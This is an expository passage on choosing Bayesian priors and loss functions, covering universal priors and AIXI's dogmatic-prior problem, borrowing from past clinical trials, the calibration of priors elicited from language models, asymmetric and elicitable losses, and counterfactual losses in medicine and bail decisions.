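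The maximum entropy rule needs constraints, which the agent may not know. For example, an agent that has seen ten deliveries with an average delay of half a day doesn't know that the long-run average is half a day. When there are infinitely many discrete outcomes, no distribution can be flat over all of them, so maximum entropy gives no answer without a constraint, and there is no general theory of which constraint to add. For continuous quantities, entropy also depends on the scale. An agent that knows only the range of a cube's possible sizes will choose a flat distribution over either side length or volume, depending on which it uses to measure entropy.

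### A prior over everything a computer could produce

The rules so far need a model of the data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that doesn't, because it covers every pattern that a computer program could generate. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a computer's output begins with that sequence when its program is a string of random bits. The random bits match a particular 10-bit program with probability 1 in 1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability about 1 in a million, so patterns with short programs get more probability. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

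Which programs are short depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. One such machine can imitate another if it first reads a translator. If the translator is 50 bits long, any sequence's complexity on the first machine is at most 50 bits higher than on the second. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this difference is tolerable for prediction. When the sequence follows a deterministic rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors to that bound.

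They then prove that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. Their subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It holds a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses whatever actions have the highest expected future reward. (Nobody could build it exactly, because its choices are not computable.) Take any fixed routine that a computer could follow, a small number ε, and rewards between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior* from two parts:

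ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ξ is an ordinary universal prior. The other part, ν, is an environment that behaves as ξ predicts while the agent follows the routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The relative weight of ν is 1/(1 + ε). As long as the agent follows the routine, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the agent's observations can't change their relative weights. Departing from the routine has an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), because the reward is zero under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The agent will therefore keep to the routine whenever it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so.

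With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a 91% probability to being punished for any departure from its routine, so it expects a departure to be worth at most 0.091. Suppose it plays a slot machine whose left lever pays 0.2 on average and whose right lever pays 0.9, and its routine is always to pull the left. If it initially expects more than 0.1 from the left lever and keeps seeing it pay about 0.2, it will never try the right one. It will learn exactly what the left lever pays, so it will predict everything it sees very well.

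This prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule, but more data do not correct it. The inspectors' estimates on the production line converged because the data arrived regardless of what they believed. AIXI's prior, however, affects its actions, which determine the data it gets. Leike and Hutter point out that Bayesian agents that learn by acting, not only AIXI, are generally vulnerable to this problem if someone can reweight the prior freely.

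Under an *indifference prior*, an agent with a fixed lifetime considers all actions equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these strange priors are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude them. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short translators, but then the choice of standard machine matters, and the requirement may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's count, the dogmatic machine for ε = 0.1 needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The length of the translator the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the routine is, and "always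 pull the left lever" is very simple.

A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever machine defines its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet its performance guarantee by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad. A Bayesian agent learns to act well without extra exploration if its environment always lets it recover from mistakes and it looks far enough ahead.

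Wald's criterion for excluding bad procedures does not help here. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy, however foolish, is beaten by another across all computable environments, because every policy earns more reward than its rivals in some of them.

### Priors from past data

An agent that has records of similar cases can build a prior from them. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients responded to a drug in an earlier trial, and a company is planning a new trial with 20. Updating a flat prior with the earlier results gives a beta distribution with parameters 61 and 41, which becomes the prior for the new trial. Its effective sample size is 102, so the old patients will outweigh the new ones by five to one.

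This is reasonable only if the old patients are like the new ones. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect the new trial to differ from the old one in any particular direction. It can fail if doctors have improved the rest of the treatment, the new patients are sicker, or the definition of a response has changed.

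A *power prior* reduces the influence of past data by raising their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1. Each old patient then counts as a fraction a of a new one, and the prior becomes a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 60a and 1 + 40a. A *robust mixture* gives most of its weight to the prior from past data and the rest to a vague prior. Bayes' rule then shifts the weight towards whichever prior predicted the new results better. The table shows the estimated response rate for two possible results of the new trial. The mixture starts with 80% of its weight on the prior from the earlier trial and 20% on a flat prior.

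| Use of the earlier trial | 8 of 20 respond | 4 of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 40.9% | 22.7% |
| Power prior, a = 0.1 | 46.9% | 34.4% |
| Power prior, a = 0.5 | 54.2% | 48.6% |
| Full use (a = 1) | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Robust mixture | 53.2% | 24.5% |

If the company continues only with drugs whose estimated response rate is above 50%, and 8 of the 20 patients respond, it will drop this drug at a = 0.1 and continue with it at a = 0.5. The decision can therefore depend on a, which somebody has to choose. In the MYPAN trial the doctors made that judgement, so the past data did not replace expert opinion.

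The mixture automatically gives the earlier trial much less weight, but only when the new data conflict strongly with it. If 4 of 20 patients respond, the weight on the earlier trial falls from 80% to 6%. If 8 of 20 respond, it falls only to 78%, because 20 patients are too few to show clearly that the response rate has changed.

With several past trials, the analyst can use the differences between them to judge how different the next one might be. A *hierarchical prior* treats each trial's true response rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the trials. Suppose three trials with 1,000 patients each had response rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. Pooling all the patients gives a rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but the three trials' rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The prior for a fourth trial has to allow for this variation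 and for uncertainty about an average estimated from only three trials, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²/3), or 11.5 points. A beta prior with that spread has an effective sample size of 17, which means that the 3,000 past patients provide about as much information about the new trial's response rate as 17 patients from that trial would.

Even this may be too confident, because three trials give little information about how much trials vary. If their true rates are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between trials runs from 5 to 63 points. The analyst therefore needs a prior for that standard deviation too, and with so few trials, the choice of prior will affect the answer.

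The US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), gives "borrowing" from earlier trials as an example of an appropriate use of Bayesian methods. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, companies have to specify the borrowing in advance and protect against a conflict between the prior and the new data, for instance by discounting the earlier data. Ji expects borrowing to become more common as drugs target smaller groups of patients. Trials in these smaller groups also have the least new data for checking whether the earlier patients were similar.

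### Asking a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a great deal of published knowledge and can suggest a prior in minutes. Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, summarise most of the early proposals. In 2024 Selby and colleagues asked models for priors directly and found the priors similar to those of human experts, but overconfident and biased. Gouk and Gao used a model to generate synthetic data and derived a prior from it. In 2025 Riegler and colleagues tried three chatbots on real regression problems. All three got the direction of the effects right, but some gave priors that were too narrow or too wide. Arai and colleagues reported that such priors could reduce the number of patients a trial needs.

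Evans and colleagues tried the idea on data from 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for a prior on the hazard ratio, the death rate under a short course of radiotherapy with larger doses divided by the rate under the standard course. The chatbots' median estimates were 1.54, 1.10 and 1.07, and a radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. Evans and colleagues report that the resulting posteriors were almost identical, with medians of about 2.7 and a 97.5% probability that the short course was worse. They conclude that getting priors from chatbots is preferable to eliciting them from experts.

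But these posteriors do not follow from the priors. Grok's prior put 95% of its probability between 0.89 and 1.28. The data alone give an estimate of 2.76, with a wide interval from 0.99 to 10.4. Combining the two with the usual normal approximation gives a posterior median of about 1.09 rather than the published 2.71. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for Gemini. The informative priors seem to have had almost no effect on the published calculation, whereas with the correct posteriors the choice of chatbot would have mattered.

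In two studies, the intervals that language models gave for their estimates contained the truth far less often than they should have. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and the labour market, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that a model could not repeat a published figure. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues' *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which used rough estimation questions, 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time.

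Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not reliably help. The models were also biased on one set of health questions, where their median estimate was 18% and the true median was 40%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*. They set aside 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the model's interval, and chose q so that about 95% of these ratios were at or below it. The corrected interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate. If a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, and q is 3, the corrected interval runs from 8% to 32%. They found that q was typically between 2 and 5 and say that the intervals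 widen by that factor, but their formula makes the intervals 2q times as wide, or four to ten times.

After the correction, most of the intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The method needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, and it assumes that the question of interest resembles them. The questions with known answers play much the same role as the seed questions in Cooke's classical model.

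### When does an informative prior beat a flat one?

A prior can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong, because it reduces the effect of noise in the data. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give a rule for when the benefit exceeds the harm. It applies to a regression with standardised, uncorrelated predictors. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, n the number of observations, τ the prior's standard deviation, and δ the distance between the prior's centre and the true coefficient. With a flat prior, the expected squared error of the estimate is σ²/n. With the informative prior, the estimate gives the centre a weight of w = σ²/(σ² + nτ²), and the expected squared error is

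w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

The first term is the harm from a wrong centre, and the second is the remaining noise. Comparing the total with σ²/n and rearranging shows that the informative prior does at least as well when

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

Suppose σ = 1 and τ = 0.2. With 20 observations, a flat prior gives an expected squared error of 0.050.

| Error in the prior's centre (δ) | Helps with up to | Expected squared error, n = 20 |
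|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Any number of observations | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 100 observations | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 5 observations | 0.087 |

A wrong centre does more harm when the prior is overconfident. If τ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a prior with its centre off by 0.3 would help only up to 11 observations, not 100. An analyst can't use the rule to decide in advance whether to use a prior, because δ depends on the unknown coefficient.

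A flat prior is also easy to beat. A statistician with little data would normally use a prior centred on zero, which pulls estimates towards no effect. If the language model's prior has the same width, it is better only when its centre is closer to the true coefficient than zero is. If the true coefficient is 0.3, a centre of 0.5 is better than zero, but a centre of 0.7 is worse, even though it has the right sign.

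### Zou and Liu's test

Zou and Liu compared priors from language models with the best of several zero-centred priors, including some whose width the data determine. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a description of each problem and its variable names, and asked for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient. They then fitted the regressions to small random samples and measured how well they predicted the remaining cases.

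A good result could mean only that the model had memorised a famous data set, so they included several controls. When they hid the variable names, Claude answered with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, so any benefit must come from the names. They also used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training had ended. When they attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns of the New York data, the priors followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. Finally, they made up problems from formulas in physics and economics without showing the model the formulas. The model got every sign right and gave irrelevant variables a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. These controls rule out memorised rows of data as the explanation for the New York result, though the model may still have used memorised general relationships,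 such as larger houses costing more, as a human expert would.

Asking repeatedly did not help. The errors in the priors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question, and the two companies' models. By the formula for correlated experts, 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 carry as much information as 1.05 independent ones. An analyst who treated them as independent would understate the standard deviation of their average by a factor of more than four. When Zou and Liu averaged 20 real answers, the average was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

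Much of the shared error arises because the models estimate each variable's effect on its own, while the regression needs its effect with the other variables held fixed. Suppose a house's price depends on its floor area, with a coefficient of 0.6, and not on its number of rooms once the area is known. If area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8, houses with more rooms will still tend to cost more, and a regression on rooms alone will give a coefficient of 0.48. The models tended to give figures like 0.48 when the regression needed 0. Neither rewording the question nor converting the answers mathematically fixed this.

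The results for samples of 20 are below. The error is the root mean squared error, which measures how far off the predictions typically are. The New York prior came from Gemini and the others from Claude.

| Problem | Error with the model's prior | Error with the best zero-centred prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.011 | 1.074 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.691 | 0.714 | −3.2% |
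| Progression of diabetes | 0.846 | 0.852 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.162 | 1.726 | +25% |

Only the New York gain is clear. It shrank to 2.2% with 50 observations and disappeared by 100. The gain on the partly simulated data disappeared by 35 observations. The language model's prior did worse on the real California data because of a few extreme houses. It did better without them, so which prior is better there depends on how much occasional large errors matter.

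Zou and Liu then applied the method to 18 further problems, selected by a rule written in advance. With 20 observations, the language model's prior reduced the error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on the other four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, so no expert could have done well on them either. All 18 priors came from the cheaper model, so the results don't show how a stronger one would have done.

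The models' uncertainty estimates were again unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu therefore recommend keeping only the centre of the model's prior and using the data to set its width. In a test where the true coefficients were random, so that the model's knowledge was useless, this did about a quarter as much harm as using the model's own widths. On the three problems where the model's centre was good, it raised the error by 0.5% to 2.5%.

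They also tried to screen out bad priors with a test that rejected the model's centre if it was too far from the data, but the test accepted two of the harmful priors. A robust mixture, like the one for past trials, was safer. Across all 40 comparisons on the 18 problems, its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 13.9% for the screening test. Both methods can only detect a prior that disagrees with the data. If house prices in the sample reflect past discrimination against a neighbourhood, and the model learned the same pattern from its training text, the prior and the data will agree and neither method will detect the bias.

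## Why does the choice of loss function matter, and why do default choices mislead?

Updating a prior gives an agent a probability distribution, but many tasks require a single number. A hospital has to order a definite quantity of blood, and a surveyor has to put one value on a house. The best number depends on the loss function. Analysts who use squared error or percentage error out of habit have also chosen a loss function, and it may poorly reflect the actual consequences of errors.

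### One distribution, four best estimates

Suppose a hospital will need 1 unit of a rare blood type next week with probability 40%, and 2, 3 or 8 units with probability 20% each. Write y for the number it will need and a for its estimate.

Under *squared error*, the loss is (a − y)², and its expected value splits into two parts:

E[(a − y)²] = (a − E[y])² + Var(y)

The variance doesn't depend on the estimate, so the best estimate is the mean, which is 3.

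Under *absolute error*, the loss is |a − y|. Raising the estimate a by a small amount increases the loss by that amount if y is below a, and reduces it by the same amount if y is above. Raising a therefore lowers the expected loss as long as y is more likely to be above a than below it, so the best estimate is the median, which is 2.

Under *0–1 loss*, a correct estimate has a loss of 0 and every wrong one has a loss of 1. The expected loss is the probability of being wrong, so the best estimate is the mode (the most probable value), which is 1.

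None of these losses penalizes a shortage more than an equal surplus. Suppose each missing unit adds nine times as much loss as each spare one. Raising the estimate slightly then increases the expected loss from a surplus at a rate of 1 × P(y < a) and reduces the expected loss from a shortage at a rate of 9 × P(y > a). For a continuous quantity, these rates are equal when 90% of the probability is below the estimate and 10% is above it, so the best estimate is the 90% quantile. Here that is 8, the smallest order that covers the need with a probability of at least 90%.

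| Estimate | Squared error | Absolute error | 0–1 loss | Shortage nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 2.0 | **0.6** | 18 |
| 2 | 7.8 | **1.8** | 0.8 | 13 |
| 3 | **6.8** | 2.0 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 8 | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | **5** |

With a cost ratio of k, the best estimate is the k / (1 + k) quantile. That level is one minus the treatment threshold, 1 / (1 + k), because the physician faced the same trade-off with only two actions.

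For a continuous quantity, 0–1 loss needs a margin of error, because every exact value has probability zero. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) explains that if estimates within a distance c of the true value count as correct, the best estimate is the midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2c. This midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks. Such a loss can make sense with a wide margin. For example, some researchers count a two-month survival forecast as correct if the patient dies after one to four months.

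The estimate depends on how costs grow with the error, as well as on the cost ratio. With a ratio of nine, the estimate is the 90% quantile if costs are proportional to the error, but a different value, called an *expectile*, if they rise with the square of the error. For a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the quantile is 126 and the expectile is 117.

### A loss that grows faster on one side

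The economist Hal Varian proposed another asymmetric loss in 1975, called LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

L(a, θ) = e^(c(a − θ)) − c(a − θ) − 1

LINEX loss penalizes overestimates more when c is positive and underestimates more when c is negative. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) calculates that with c = 1, an overestimate of 4 has a loss of 49.6. An underestimate of the same size has a loss of 3.0. For errors of 0.1, the two losses are nearly equal, so the ratio between them depends on the size of the error.

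The expected loss is

e^(ca) × E[e^(−cθ)] − c(a − E[θ]) − 1

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the Bayes estimate, which *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020) credits to Arnold Zellner:

a = −(1/c) ln E[e^(−cθ)]

If the posterior is normal with mean m and variance v, then E[e^(−cθ)] = e^(−cm + c²v/2), and the estimate simplifies to

a = m − cv/2

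Suppose a surveyor's posterior for a house's value has a mean of $500,000, and overvaluing the house is worse than undervaluing it. The table compares LINEX loss (c = 0.1 per thousand dollars) with a loss that weights each dollar of overvaluation nine times as heavily as a dollar of undervaluation.

| Posterior standard deviation | Best estimate under LINEX | Best estimate under the nine-to-one loss |
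|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $420,000 | $449,000 |
| $20,000 | $480,000 | $474,000 |
| $2,000 | $499,800 | $497,400 |

The LINEX adjustment is proportional to the variance, so it almost disappears as data accumulate, while the nine-to-one estimate stays 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) proves a general version of the LINEX result: the estimate differs from the one under squared error only by a second-order term, which shrinks faster than the uncertainty. But if the agent is predicting a future quantity, much of the variance remains however much data it has. The hospital's need for blood will still vary from week to week after years of records, so the asymmetry of its loss will still matter.

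Someone also has to choose c. According to *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024), analysts have asked experts, searched over a grid of values or fixed a plausible value in advance, but none of these choices establishes what value to use in a new application. Copying c from another study is risky because its value depends on the units. For example, the surveyor's 0.1 per thousand dollars is 0.0001 per dollar.

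### How an informed forecaster loses to a constant

Gneiting used a simulation to show what happens when nobody tells forecasters which loss applies. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead. Its value on day t is Z², where Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that depends on the previous day:

σ²(t) = 0.20 Z²(t − 1) + 0.75 σ²(t − 1) + 0.05

The *statistician* knows this formula and the current variance, and forecasts the true mean for the day, σ²(t). The *optimist* forecasts 5 every day, and the *pessimist* forecasts 0.05 every day. The asset's long-run average is 1. With x as the forecast and y as the actual value, these were the average errors over 100,000 days:

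| Error measure | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist | "Mr. Bayes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (x − y)² | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 | 5.07 |
| Absolute error, \|x − y\| | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Absolute percentage error, \|x − y\| / y | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 | 1.00 |
| Relative error, \|x − y\| / x | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 | 0.75 |

The statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist beats the statistician on relative error, even though both ignore the market.

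The last column shows the results for a fourth forecaster, whom Gneiting calls Mr. Bayes. He knows what the statistician knows, but he also knows which measure will apply and gives the best forecast for it. For squared error he gives the mean, as the statistician does. For absolute error he gives the median, which is only 0.455 times the mean because the asset usually has a low value and occasionally a very high one. The statistician's forecasts are too high for absolute error, and their average error is slightly larger than that of the pessimist's forecasts, which are too low.

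Percentage error divides by the actual value, so any sizeable forecast gets an enormous penalty on days when the asset is worth almost nothing. A forecast very close to zero is never wrong by more than about 100%, so Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day. This minimizes the expected percentage error but is useless to anyone who wants to know what the asset will be worth. Relative error has the opposite bias because it divides by the forecast. An overestimate is never wrong by more than 100%, but an underestimate can be wrong by any amount, so Mr. Bayes forecasts 2.366 times the mean.

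In *Point predictions and elicitability*, Ziegel (2025) reran the simulation and got the same winners, including the pessimist's narrow win on absolute error (0.94 against 0.95). Ziegel concludes that asking someone for their "best point prediction" is usually not a well-defined task. The simulation uses an extremely skewed quantity, which exaggerates the differences. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and mode coincide, so squared and absolute error favour the same forecast, but sales, costs and waiting times are often skewed.

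### Which measures people use

Gneiting also counted the error measures used in the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that summarised forecasting performance with an average error, 177 used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error. Some used more than one.

Businesses have different habits. These are the percentages of respondents who used each measure in four surveys that Gneiting collected:

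| Survey published in | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The most popular measure in the three later surveys was percentage error, which rewards forecasts close to zero. It may be popular because percentages are easy to compare across products that sell in different quantities. But a manager whose bonus depends on a low percentage error has a reason to forecast too low. In the blood example, an estimate of 1 unit has the lowest expected percentage error, but the hospital should order 8 given its real costs. Gneiting advises organisations to reconsider the measure.

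### Features that a loss function can draw out

A decision-maker can ask for a feature of the forecaster's distribution, such as its mean, instead of announcing a loss, and then score the answer with a loss that rewards reporting that feature. Statisticians call a feature *elicitable* if there is a loss for which reporting its true value gives a lower expected loss than any other report, for every distribution under consideration. Such a loss rewards honest reports of a single number, just as proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities.

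The mean is elicitable because squared error rewards reporting it, and so do many other losses. For any strictly convex function φ (one whose graph curves upwards), one can use

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

If the true mean is m, reporting x instead of m raises the expected loss by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the height of the curve φ at m above its tangent at x, which is positive unless x = m. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error.

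Specifying the feature to forecast does not determine how to rank two imperfect forecasters. Suppose the true mean is 10, one forecaster says 5, and another says 16. The first ranks higher under squared error, because 5 is off by 5 and 16 is off by 6. The second ranks higher under the loss given by φ(y) = −ln y, which depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true value, because 16 is 1.6 times the mean while 5 is half of it. A forecast of 10 would score best under both losses.

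Every quantile is also elicitable, through an asymmetric loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates. Some popular features of a distribution are not elicitable. Banks often measure risk by the *value-at-risk*, a high quantile of the money they could lose, and by the *conditional value-at-risk* or *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases (the worst 10% at the 90% level). Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk is not elicitable.

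No loss function always makes the conditional value-at-risk, here the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, the best report. For example, portfolio A will certainly lose $10 million, while portfolio B loses $20 million with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Both have a conditional value-at-risk of $10 million, because half of B's worst 10% of cases lose $20 million and the other half lose nothing. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the worst 10% of cases consist of 2.5% that lose $20 million and 7.5% that lose $10 million, so the conditional value-at-risk is $12.5 million. But a loss function that made $10 million the best report for both A and B would also make it the best report for the coin toss, because each report's expected loss under the coin toss is the average of its expected losses under A and B.

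Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that, under mild conditions, conditional value-at-risk becomes elicitable if the forecaster also reports value-at-risk. The coin-toss argument fails for the pair because A and B have different values-at-risk, $10 million and zero. Variance also isn't elicitable alone, but *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives the mean and variance as an elicitable pair. A forecaster can report the means of y and y² under squared error, and the variance is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y.

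*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this remedy only allows the joint estimates to be compared. A regulator can rank two banks' pairs of forecasts, but can't use the same loss to rank their conditional values-at-risk separately.

### May a loss depend on what would have happened otherwise?

Every loss so far depends only on the action and on what actually happens. Some people also care about what another action would have caused. A physician may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived without treatment than to fail to save one whom treatment would have saved. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call a loss *counterfactual* if it can depend on the outcomes of all available actions, including those the agent did not take.

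Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that such losses can give absurd advice. Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The outcomes are independent. Switching saves a player whom the first gun would have killed with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and kills one who would have survived with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, with utilities of −1 and +0.5, switching has an expected utility of

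0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21

The rule recommends keeping the more dangerous gun.

Choosing a 1/6 risk over a 1/7 risk looks less absurd in other cases. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine two antidotes for a snakebite. One fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails for the 1/7 with a different condition. Switching from the first to the second would sacrifice particular people who would otherwise have lived. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Koch, Imai and Strzalecki apply the same numbers to a bail hearing, where 1/6 of arrestees would be rearrested if released and 1/7 if the judge required cash bail. A judge might reasonably release them, because bail would push some people into crimes they would not otherwise have committed, and the judge may care more about harm the state causes than about crimes it fails to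 prevent.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose fixing the roulette case by calculating each gun's survival probability first and applying the asymmetry afterwards. Switching then has a positive utility of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. Koch and colleagues reply that this fix is ambiguous. The original utility can be written in several ways that agree when each outcome is life or death but disagree when probabilities replace the outcomes. One of them still recommends the more dangerous gun.

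A second objection is that avoiding counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with three options for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1) for 1/6 of patients, latent tuberculosis (4) for 5/6 |
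| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) for 1/2, cured with side effects (5) for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) for 5/6, cured without side effects (6) for 1/6 |

Suppose a physician prefers whichever of two options would be better for more patients, and a patient's outcomes under different options are independent. Strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58% of patients, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58%. A physician who starts with no treatment and switches each time a trial finds a better option will move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment for 69% of patients.

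Koch and colleagues answer both objections by defining preferences over complete descriptions, which include the outcomes under the actions the agent did not take. Minimising an expected counterfactual loss then satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and violations appear only when someone looks at the actual outcomes alone. The circle in the physician's preferences disappears if the physician uses one loss for all three options, such as the number of other options that would have been better for the patient. The expected value of this loss is 0.89 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 1.11 for weak ones, so no treatment ranks first and weak antibiotics rank last.

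This shows that counterfactual losses can be coherent, but coherence is a weak requirement, since a person who keeps the more dangerous gun can also satisfy the axioms. The ranking of the tuberculosis treatments is also awkward because it depends on an option the physician will not choose. If only no treatment and strong antibiotics are available, the same loss favours strong antibiotics, but adding the third option changes the decision to no treatment.

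A more practical obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial survive. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save every patient who would have died without it and kill every patient who would have lived. With the roulette utilities, the drug has an expected utility of 0 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, but a trial of any size would look the same in both.

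Koch and Imai prove that ordinary data, such as those from a randomised trial, can always determine the difference in expected loss between two policies only if the loss is *additive*. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one action, possibly plus a term that is the same for every action. The do-no-harm loss is not additive, because it depends on whether the same patient would live under one treatment and die under the other.

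With only two actions, any additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss. With three or more actions, the rankings can differ. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and wants to penalize detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. The expected penalty depends on the arrestee's chance of committing no crime after release, which can be estimated from suitable data. An ordinary loss can't include this penalty directly, because its value for detention depends only on what happens in detention. If release and detention were the only options, the judge could replace the penalty with an equal bonus for releasing people who commit no crime. With supervision as a third option, that bonus would also make release more attractive relative to supervision, which the judge did not intend.

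### When a report has many users

Unlike the hospital and the judge, a scientist who publishes an estimate often doesn't know which decision is at stake. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1955 to treating scientific tests as decisions in Wald's sense, according to the summary of his paper in *R.A. Fisher* (2018). Neyman (1956) answered that the idea of a "cost function for faulty judgments" was much older than Wald and seemed to go back to Laplace, followed by Gauss. But the idea's history doesn't settle whose cost function a scientist should use.

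Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, gives a recent version of the objection. The cost of wrongly concluding that the planet is warming differs with every decision that relies on the conclusion, so there is no single figure to put into a loss function. A factory that tests its own products is in a simpler position, and Machete derives the best cut-off for it. Suppose 90% of devices are good, and a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 averages 0 for good devices and 3 for faulty ones. If passing a faulty device costs k times as much as rejecting a good one, the factory should reject any device that measures above

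1.5 − (1/3) ln(k/9)

At k = 1 this rejects 1.3% of good devices, and at k = 50 it rejects 18%. The conventional 5% significance level is best only if k is about 5.8, so a scientist who uses it by default has still chosen a loss. Machete suggests that drug trials should aim to limit false positives without assigning them a loss, but any particular limit also implies a trade-off between false positives and rejecting drugs that work.

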